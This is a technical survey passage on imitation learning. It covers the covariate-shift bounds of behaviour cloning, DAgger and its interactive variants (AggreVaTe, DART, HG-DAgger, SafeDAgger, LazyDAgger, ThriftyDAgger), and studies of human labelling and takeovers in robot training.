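Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps costs at most H. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of H. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) derive this informally.

At each step, the cloned policy has a probability ε of choosing differently from the expert. After its first mistake it may be in a state that is missing from its data. In the worst case it never gets back, so a mistake at step h spoils the remaining H − h steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

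ε × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 0] = εH(H − 1)/2.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the sum is 49.5, whereas a policy that stayed in the expert's states would make one mistake per run. With 200 steps, the sum is 199, about four times as much.

The formal bound is H²ε, which is 100 in the same example, the maximum possible cost. It is twice the informal figure because ε is an average over the whole run, and the mistakes may all come at the start. A policy that is always wrong at the first step and right at the other 99 has an average error rate of 1%, yet it can fail from the first step to the last. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an environment with three states can produce this worst case, but they also show that cloning with a different training loss can often avoid the quadratic growth.

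Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use the learner has only its own last prediction, so one error makes every later item wrong until a second error reverses the first. An error rate of 1% produces about 29 wrong items in 100.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) describes the same problem in a drone that flies between trees. Human pilots steer around a tree early, so their recordings mostly show straight flight with trees off to the side. An imperfect controller will eventually head for a tree at closer range than any pilot did, and the recordings contain no examples of the hard turn it needs to make.

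The quadratic bound assumes that the learner can usually match the expert's action exactly. This is realistic for a choice between four moves but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that when a smooth, deterministic policy is learned only from demonstrations, its error in use can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own.

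### The DAgger loop

An earlier remedy, forward training, trains a separate policy for each time step on the states that the previous policies lead to. A task with 100 steps needs 100 policies, trained one after another. DAgger produces a single policy:

1. Let the expert perform the task, and train a first policy on the recorded actions.
2. Run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step, the expert's action goes ahead with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
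3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state of the run, including those where the learner acted.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Reduce β and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the learner keeps whichever policy did best on validation data.

Suppose the delivery robot slips into the shallow water in the second round. The operator labels that cell "north", but the robot follows its own choice, perhaps "east", and the operator then labels the next cell too. By the third round, the robot's data include labels that lead out of the water.

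The expert's share β is normally 1 in the first round. It can then halve every round, for example, or drop straight to 0. A gradual reduction can help because the first policies make many mistakes and may spend their runs in states that a better policy would never visit. But even a small share changes which states the run reaches. With β at 0.01 and 100 steps, the expert acts at least once in 63% of runs. The proof therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to shrink towards 0.

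### What "no regret" means

The proof treats the rounds as a repeated prediction game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and then sees its loss, which in the simplest case is the share of the round's states where the policy disagrees with the expert. If β is 0, the policy itself reached all of the round's states.

"Regret" here means the average loss of the policies the learner used, minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over all the rounds. This differs from the value lost by following the learner's policy. Suppose four successive policies disagree with the expert in 20%, 8%, 4% and 4% of their states, an average of 9%. If the best single policy would have disagreed in 3% of all those states, the regret is 6 percentage points. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

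Retraining on all the data is a known algorithm of this kind. It is called Follow-the-Leader because it always uses the policy that would have done best so far. Duisterhof and colleagues explain that the policy stabilizes because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last. If all batches are the same size, the twentieth makes up only 5% of the data, so retraining changes the policy little and the next run passes through much the same states.

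Let ε be the loss of the best single policy. With enough rounds, the average loss of the learner's policies is close to ε, and at least one of them does as well as the average. That policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of about ε in the states it reaches itself. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because its error rate is measured on the states the expert reaches.

To turn this rate into a cost, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the run. Raising t by one replaces a single decision by the expert with one by the learner. If the two agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most μ, the recoverability, which is the most value that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Going from t = 0 to t = H takes H replacements, so

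extra cost ≤ μ × H × ε.

With 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, the extra loss is at most 1 if μ is 1, and at most 5 if μ is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is 100 and the bound is 100, the same as for cloning. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field, who can easily correct a wrong step, with one on a narrow mountain ridge. The delivery robot at the mud is more like the walker on the field. Driving straight loses only 1.29 because the operator can still bring the robot to the door.

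Ross and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to μH if each round has unlimited runs. With finite data, sampling error can add up to √(2 log(1/δ)/n) to the disagreement rate, where n is the total number of runs and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Reducing this error to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 runs, or six million labels if each run has 100 steps. They expect a sharper analysis to show that far fewer runs are enough, and their experiments used only 20 rounds.

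### When the best available policy is poor

The guarantee is relative to the best policy that the learner's model can represent. If the model is too simple to steer well on the states in the data, ε is large and DAgger's policy may be bad. For example, with 100 steps, a μ of 1 and a best policy that disagrees with the expert 30% of the time, the bound allows an extra cost of 30.

More rounds do not remove this error. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) applies DAgger to learning a model of the environment and states that either the method finds good policies or no model in the class has a low error on the collected data. In the second case, the learner needs a better model class.

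The value of ε also depends on which states the early policies visit, since their mistakes determine which states the final policy must handle. Ross and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that the class contains a policy with low loss on any distribution of states, which is a strong assumption for simple controllers. Their analysis also requires a strongly convex training loss or some other way to ensure no regret. Linear models with a squared penalty on their weights meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't.

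*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports a case in which DAgger made no difference. On two animal-tracking tasks, the cloned policy had 0% accuracy, and it stayed at 0% after training on another 50 runs per task in which the model chose 90% of the actions and the expert 10%. The learner placed no markers in any of the 60 test runs. The paper attributes the failure to the complexity of the tasks and rules out covariate shift. Fifty runs per task are weak evidence for ruling it out, but they do show that a few labels in the learner's own states are not enough to fix a policy that never places a marker.

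### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task, each for 20 rounds.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering labels. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. The learner was a linear controller that computed the steering angle from the colours in the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round consisted of one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Adding more laps driven by the expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that mixes the policies from all rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

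In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the screen, chose which of four buttons to press, and received 5,000 labels per round. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance and never had to free itself. DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage when β dropped straight to 0 and 3,030 when β halved each round, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Ross and colleagues suggest the gradual version did slightly better because the planner sometimes freed Mario, so fewer labels came from the same spot. Progress was clearly slower when β fell by only a tenth per round, and that policy was still improving when the experiment ended.

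The reading task used about 6,600 handwritten words. The learner identified the letters from left to right, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. Accuracy was 82% when the learner judged each letter separately, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses. The gain was modest, probably because the previous letter is a small part of the input and a wrong guess doesn't make the next image harder to read. One version of SEARN, an older method, did about as well.

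The 2012 drone study tested DAgger on a real drone. In an indoor arena with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. In forests, the drone flew more than 3 km and avoided more than 680 trees. The pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent crashes, so the training data lacked some states that DAgger would have labelled. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

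### The same number of labels in different states

DAgger gives the learner more data in every round, so an improvement could come from the number of labels as well as from the states where they were collected. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. Their simulated robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, while the arm blocks part of the camera's view. The expert is a program that knows where every object is. They tested each policy on 511 new scenes and averaged the results over three training runs.

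| Where the labels came from | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Expert's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Learner's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| DAgger, one round after cloning | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| DAgger, three rounds after cloning | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With 26,373 labels each, training on the learner's states was 21 percentage points better than training on the expert's states. This comparison may overstate the advantage of the learner's states, because the policy that visited them presumably needed labels first. The DAgger totals include those initial labels. After one round, DAgger was 8 points ahead of the largest cloning run with about half as many labels. The second and third rounds added only about 2 points each, and neither gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

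### AggreVaTe: letting the expert finish the run

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, however much damage it does. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger using the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to predict. Over 100 steps, a policy that drives off immediately may disagree with the expert only once. It then has a lower loss than a policy that stays on the road and differs in three harmless places, so DAgger may choose the policy that drives off the cliff.

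Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records what an action costs:

1. Run the learner's policy up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Try one action there.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and record the total cost from that action onwards.
4. Add the result to all the earlier data, and train a policy that chooses actions with a low expected cost.

The delivery robot tries both the mud and the dry route, with the operator finishing each run, and learns that choosing the mud carries a penalty of 1.29. Suppose a mistake at another, equally common decision carries a penalty of 10, and the robot's model is too simple to get both decisions right. AggreVaTe prioritises getting the decision with the larger penalty right, while DAgger gives neither priority.

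The guarantee has the same form as before, with an extra cost of at most H times the average error plus the regret. It doesn't need the factor μ, because the error already measures the cost of each wrong action. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the error can be negative when the comparison is with the expert, so the learner may improve on an expert who is not optimal. It also shows that DAgger is a special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's.

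AggreVaTe can fail when the expert is much more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so that road scores well whenever the expert finishes the run. The learner therefore chooses it and eventually falls, although it could have managed the safe road.

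AggreVaTe also requires more expert effort per data point. In a 100-step run, the expert drives for about 50 steps on average to produce one data point, whereas a DAgger run of the same length produces 100 labels. AggreVaTe also requires a way to measure the cost, which DAgger doesn't. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts both methods to language models that repair software.

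### Interactive but not selective

DAgger requires a label for every state the learner reaches, so the kart expert also had to label stretches where the learner already steered correctly. Once a policy agrees with the expert in 99% of its states, 99% of the labels only repeat the action it would have taken. Chernova and Veloso's car would have driven through many of those states without querying the expert, and Judah and colleagues' learner would have picked one state from the whole sample to query.

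Unnecessary labels do little harm if the expert is a program, as in the Mario game, or if the answers are already recorded, as with the handwritten words. But a person would have to supply all 20,000 labels for 20 laps of the kart track. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes later variants that reduce this work. Some query the expert only when the model is uncertain, and others let the expert decide when to take control.

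## How well people label states the robot has chosen

DAgger's guarantees assume that the expert can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this, but a person who labels a recording of the robot's run has to choose actions without seeing their effects. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether people label such states well enough for DAgger to beat ordinary demonstrations. They call DAgger's way of collecting data robot-centric sampling, because the robot's policy determines which states are labeled. In human-centric sampling, the person operates the robot by remote control (teleoperation), and the learner is trained to copy the recorded actions.

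### Ten students and a cluttered table

The robot had to push one of four objects until its centre was at least 10 cm from the centres of the other three. At each step it could rotate its base by up to 1.5° and extend or retract its arm by up to 1 cm. The learner, a deep neural network, chose these movements from an overhead camera image.

Ten UC Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the learning algorithms acted as experts. After practising both methods, each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. These were the starting data for both conditions. In the human-centric condition, the student gave 40 more demonstrations in the same way. In the robot-centric condition, the robot made 40 runs in two rounds of 20. Afterwards, the student watched each run at half speed and labelled it by marking with a mouse how the arm should have moved, while an overlay on the image showed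 the size of the marked movement.

Each condition therefore had 60 demonstrations per student. The researchers tested every policy from 30 new starting positions. Policies trained by teleoperation succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on labels for the robot's own runs. Boyalakuntla and colleagues, who used a program as the expert, found the reverse.

### Inconsistent labels or harder states

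People may label badly because they cannot see the effect of a label. An operator who pushes too far with the controller sees the arm overshoot and corrects it a moment later. In the video, the robot carries on with its own action whatever the student marks, so the student cannot see when a label is too large.

To check this, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to give five demonstrations by teleoperation and then reproduce their own controls with the mouse. The two sets of controls had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, so the teleoperated controls account for only about 36% of the variation in the rotation labels and 5% in the translation labels. The students were labelling their own demonstrations, so the strange situations a failing robot gets into can't explain the mismatch. But a low correlation doesn't always mean bad labels. Two different pushes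 may both work, and if a student extended the arm at a nearly constant speed, there would be little variation in translation to reproduce.

The other explanation is that the robot's mistakes create states that need harder corrections. People who did the task themselves mostly moved the arm forwards and sideways. A robot that has gone past the objects may have to back up or change direction sharply, and the network has to learn these manoeuvres from the same number of demonstrations.

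The researchers measured how well each network predicted the labels in ten demonstrations held back from the student's data. The average error was 2.1 mm and 0.5° in the human-centric condition, and 3.4 mm and 0.8° in the robot-centric one. They describe both differences as statistically significant, but the differences are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their combined standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Comparing each student's two results directly might reduce the uncertainty enough to reach that threshold.

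The network may have predicted the labels poorly because they were inconsistent, which would cause errors even in easy states, or because the right corrections were complicated, though consistently labeled. The larger error cannot show which, because the held-back labels in the robot-centric condition came mostly from the same mouse and video. The design also cannot separate the effects of the lack of feedback and the switch from a controller to a mouse.

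One further condition could have trained a policy on mouse labels for the students' own teleoperated runs, which would have shown the effect of the labelling method in ordinary states. Another could have had students teleoperate the robot out of the states where it had gone wrong, which would have shown the effect of the harder states with the same controller.

### Whether a more flexible model makes DAgger unnecessary

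Laskey and colleagues also compared the two kinds of sampling in simulation, with a program as the expert. They generated 100 grids of 15 by 15 cells, each with one goal and penalties in 8% of the cells. Moves did not go as intended 16% of the time, and the horizon was 30.

Robot-centric sampling did better with a linear model, which was too simple to represent the expert's policy, but neither method reached the expert's performance. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods matched the expert equally fast. They still matched the expert, but more slowly, when the researchers replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time. Random mistakes average out given enough data, but a person's consistent bias, such as always marking too small a movement, would not.

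The H²ε bound for behaviour cloning explains why flexibility helps, because the penalty for covariate shift nearly disappears when the error rate on the expert's states is close to zero. With 30 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss is at most 0.9. The grids also helped cloning because a 30-step run contained about five stray moves, so the expert's demonstrations already showed how to recover. They would show this less often in a more predictable environment.

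Even a very flexible model can fail if all its demonstrations come from states the expert visits. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One version was trained by cloning 800 successful expert runs. The other was trained with DAgger on 200 expert runs and 600 corrective runs, collected over three rounds. On the four tasks, DAgger's success rates were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%, against 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% for cloning. An automated expert supplied the corrections, so the experiment did not test the quality of human labels.

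Harder states can also cause problems without any human error. In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a robot had to move to a target on a plane. The robot's mass was 1 in most of the plane but 4 in a region beyond the target. The expert used a different linear rule for each mass, but the learner could represent only one. Teleoperated runs stayed where the mass was 1, so the learner matched the expert there. With robot-centric sampling, the robot strayed into the heavy region and collected labels that followed the other rule. The learner had to fit one rule to both sets of labels and never reached the expert's performance.

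### A tree on which DAgger never recovers

Laskey and colleagues prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, a robot descends a tree in three steps, going left or right at each. The learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the top, then keeps left on the left side of the tree and right on the right side. In the proof, a robot that chooses left at the top has a 1/4 chance of slipping to the right side.

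"Always left" is the better policy. It disagrees with the expert only after a slip, and then it does so twice, so it averages 0.5 disagreements per run. "Always right" disagrees once in every run, at the top.

Training here amounts to a majority vote over all the labels. A typical demonstration contributes three lefts, and one with a slip contributes one left and two rights. Over many demonstrations, lefts outnumber rights by five to one, so cloning learns the policy "always left".

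DAgger uses the same vote to choose its first policy. If rights happen to outnumber lefts in the starting demonstrations, that policy is "always right". Every run then goes down the right side of the tree, and the expert labels it with one left and two rights. Each run adds to the majority for right, so the learner never tries the other policy.

This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best single policy on the states the learner has visited. On the states in these runs, "always right" disagrees with the expert one time in three, and "always left" would disagree two times in three. The learner therefore has no regret as the proof defines it, although it has the worse policy.

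The failure requires an unlucky start. If k of the m starting demonstrations are atypical, they contain 2k rights and 3m − 2k lefts, so rights win only if k is more than three quarters of m. With a slip probability of 1/4, the chance of this is:

- 25% with one starting demonstration;
- 1.6% with five;
- about 4 in 10 million with twenty.

The students' robots each began with twenty demonstrations, so the theorem does not explain why their policies did worse. Their neural network could also choose different actions in different states, which avoids the difficulty in the tree. Laskey and colleagues mention a more expressive model as one remedy, though it may need more data. Another remedy is AggreVaTe, which would give the mistake at the top of the tree more weight than the agreement below it.

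### Adding noise to the expert's commands

If people demonstrate better than they label, one solution is to have them demonstrate how to recover from errors. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's commands during teleoperation. The robot drifts off course, and the recording captures how the expert steers it back. The expert stays in control and sees the effect of every correction.

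The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows in advance. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) estimates them in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations with the current level of noise, and train a policy on all the data so far.
2. Compare the policy's commands with the expert's in the recorded states, and measure the size and direction of the differences.
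3. Generate noise with the same pattern, scaled up or down to match a guess at the final policy's total error.
4. Return to step 1 with the new noise.

Suppose the average squared error is 0.04 for rotation and 0.01 for arm extension, and the designer expects the final policy's total squared error to be three times as large. DART then adds noise with variance 0.12 to rotation and 0.03 to extension, so the expert mostly demonstrates how to correct errors in rotation, where the policy is least accurate.

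The support for tuning the noise comes from the experiments, because the theoretical support is limited. Laskey and colleagues bound the effect of covariate shift by H√(D/2), where D measures how much the robot's runs differ from the expert's noisy ones. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the robot does something that the expert never does. They prove that Gaussian noise makes D finite, but any amount of such noise would do this. The effect can never exceed H, so the bound is informative only if D is below 2.

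In four simulated walking tasks with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger, while untuned noise of equal strength in every direction did poorly. On the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 controls, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a physical robot.

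The researchers also asked four people with experience in robotics to teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions. The robot succeeded 49% of the time with no noise, 79% with noise scaled to three times the measured error, and 72% with noise scaled to six times. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for people to handle, but with only four people, the difference between 79% and 72% could easily be chance. Nobody in the test labelled the robot's own runs, so it shows that noise improves teleoperation but not that noise beats DAgger with human experts.

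### Letting the person decide when to take over

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) keep the learner's own runs but change how the expert responds to them. They are concerned about DAgger's random switching between expert and learner, because a driver whose steering works only some of the time experiences something like a delay in the controls. People tend to overcorrect in response, as pilots sometimes do when they make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it. If the expert's actions are never carried out, the expert gets no feedback at all.

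In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives while a human expert watches. If the expert thinks the car is entering an unsafe state, they take over, bring it back to safety and return control. The learner adds only the actions from these takeovers to its data and retrains after each round. Unlike Chernova and Veloso's learner, it never requests demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues argue that such requests would bring back the disruptive switching.

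The test was to steer between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 actions, and most of the five further rounds added 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and cloning, and its collision and road departure rates were more stable. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues attribute to the apparent delay. This is plausible given their settings, because the expert's share of the actions fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the fifth, which raised the chance that control switched between expert and learner from one step to the next from about 26% to 49%. A version in which the learner always drives would have avoided the switching, but they did not test it.

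They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In 5,000 recorded steps per method, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap. The researchers warn that there is too little data for firm conclusions, and one collision could easily be luck.

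HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for judging when its policy is unreliable. The policy is a group of neural networks, and the learner records how much their outputs differ each time the expert takes over. The threshold is the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that began in states below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than runs that began above it. The researchers did not use the threshold to decide who drove, but they suggest doing so in future.

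### Takeovers that come too late

Someone has to notice a problem before correcting it, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks where people cannot react quickly. A late takeover also changes what the robot learns. If the delivery robot drifts towards the shallow water and the operator steps in only at the edge, the operator demonstrates how to turn back at the edge but not how to avoid drifting there.

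Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured this effect on a simulated humanoid with a program as the expert. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the expert took over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The average was about a fifth lower with long delays than with short ones, even though every correction came from a skilled expert.

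Their human experts, who supervised a simulated car, often took over late too. Some didn't react in time, and some waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved, so the data may contain more late takeovers than ordinary supervision would produce.

To compensate, they ask the expert to grade each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent failure). The learner uses the grades to compare stretches of driving. A stretch in which the expert stepped in despite waiting for serious errors must have been worse than one in which an alert expert saw no reason to step in. From many comparisons, the learner estimates how bad each action is, even in states the expert never labelled. It then trains a policy that copies the expert's corrections and, elsewhere, avoids actions it estimates to be bad.

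The table compares this method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), with HG-DAgger. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

| Driving task | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance travelled | 510 | 928 |
| Highway, failures | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout, failures | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection, completed | 52% | 51% |
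| Intersection, failures | 45% | 40% |

The gain was largest on the highway, where the experts had taken over more than 2,200 times. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised runs, which LfDI can learn from but HG-DAgger cannot. Without those runs, LfDI still travelled 833 units and failed half the time. The grades also had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers replaced the grades with the tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for, the distance fell to 706 units.

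Rewinding the robot is another way to undo the delay. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator of a robot hand can rewind the robot by up to five seconds and take over from an earlier position. A display first helps the operator match the robot's pose, and control then passes gradually over two seconds. During this handover, the learner records the operator's own commands, not the blended commands that the robot carries out. Rewinding suits a robot that can retrace its movements, but it cannot restore a broken object or spilled liquid.

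*GAINS* (2026) instead adapts the learning algorithm to account for people's takeover signals, which at high control frequencies are often late and inconsistent from one moment to the next. The learner estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action and assumes outcomes toward the worse end of that range when it explores.

### Corrections in training large robot policies

Human-gated takeovers have become a common way to improve VLA models after their initial training. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses them for a robot that folds clothes, so that the expert doesn't have to label states under mixed control. It treats a falling rate of takeovers as a sign that the robot needs less correction. But the rate could also fall because people become more tolerant as they come to trust the robot, as Zhu and colleagues expect.

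More recent work also gives reason to doubt that the corrections are good enough to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They judged each action by training a reference policy and estimating how long the task would take after that action, compared with how long it would take after the best action. The average ratio was 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

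The ratio may exaggerate the difference, since a few wasted steps count for more when the task is nearly finished. A person might also have good reason to do a task differently from the reference policy, such as by grasping an object from the other side. But these differences can still cause problems for a learner that copies every correction, because they give it conflicting examples.

Taking over a humanoid robot is physically awkward. In *ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics, the operator wears a headset and controls the robot's whole body by moving their own. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hand back while adapting to the robot's pose. The policy trained with HG-DAgger learned this hesitation along with the corrections. On both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

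*ROVE* instead estimates how much progress each action makes and favours the useful ones, while treating the operator's adjustment period separately from the recovery. Over three rounds of data collection, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error from a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. The learner estimates future value from the task reward alone, because if the bonus counted towards the value of earlier states, the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made the person step in.

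They compared this with a method that copies corrections alongside reinforcement learning but gives no bonus. With the bonus, a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, compared with 0% without it. The robot poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of trials with the bonus and 30% without it, though this test had only ten trials per method. People also controlled the robot for less of the training time when the bonus was used.

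In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train a model of the same name on both corrections and the robot's own practice. They train a second network to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish a task, and use its predictions to mark each recorded action as an improvement or not. The robot's policy receives this mark as an input during training. When the robot later works on its own, they set the mark to "improvement" so that the policy favours the better actions.

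Human corrections always get the favourable mark, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also describe a takeover as "a disruptive event" and note that even skilled operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own attempts to improve finer points such as speed.

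The robot trained on assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 runs without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes it completed per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the starting level. The box task had no comparison without corrections, so it is unclear how much the 720 corrected runs contributed. Two rounds of 300 runs without corrections raised the robot's success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts above 90% and its hourly output by 50%. In a stricter shirt-folding test, where the collar had to face up, it reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 runs, also without corrections.

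## ThriftyDAgger: handing control to a person when the state is new or risky

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch the robot with their full attention, which becomes impractical with several robots. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot request takeovers instead, so the person can do other work in between. The method depends on how well the robot recognises states it cannot handle, because nobody may be watching if it fails to request help.

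### What the earlier gates repaired

DAgger needs a label for every state the learner reaches, and it lets a bad learner crash. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) addresses both problems with SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts that it will, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only these states to the learner's data. Zhang and Cho chose a threshold that marked about a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe.

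SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with a program as the expert. SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 70,000 labels over three rounds. DAgger chose which states to label at random from those it had visited. SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round.

However, a learner whose action is close to the expert's isn't always safe. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out that an untrained learner can match the expert by chance in a dangerous state it has never seen. So they train an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn the same task, and measure how much the networks' actions vary. The learner acts only if its action is close to the expert's and the variance is low.

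On a simulated pendulum, the difference test alone let the learner act in scattered regions, some dangerous, while the variance test kept it near states in its data. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar states as safe, although some tasks force even an expert to pass close to danger, and that they give no procedure for choosing the thresholds.

SafeDAgger had another fault. It uses the same threshold for handing over and taking back, so control can switch repeatedly while the prediction hovers around that value. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

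burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, and two takeovers of ten actions involve four. If L is 5, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, for the same 20 actions.

LazyDAgger hands control to the person when the robot's proposed action is predicted to differ from the person's by more than a threshold, and returns control only when the difference is well below that threshold. During a takeover, it can measure the difference directly instead of predicting it. It also adds noise to the person's actions, as DART does. On three simulated movement tasks, it switched control 46% to 79% fewer times than SafeDAgger.

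When a real robot smoothed and folded fabric, LazyDAgger's rule succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches of control, while SafeDAgger's succeeded in 2 of 10 with 53 switches. The person performed more actions under LazyDAgger, 43 compared with 34. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the right one.

### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger keeps the ensemble and the stricter rule for taking back control, and fills the two gaps that Menda and colleagues left. It hands control to a person if either of two signals is too high.

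**Novelty** is the variance of the actions output by five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the expert's data. If the networks output turns of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they output −20, −15, 5, 30 and 40 degrees, the variance is 566, and the state is probably unlike any in the data. If an action has several components, the learner averages their variances.

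**Risk** is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach the goal from this state under its own policy. The learner trains the Q network on its own runs and the person's. The training target is 1 in a goal state and γ times the estimate for the next state everywhere else. The experiments use a γ of 0.9999, so discounting barely lowers Q: a state 100 steps from certain success has a value of 0.99.

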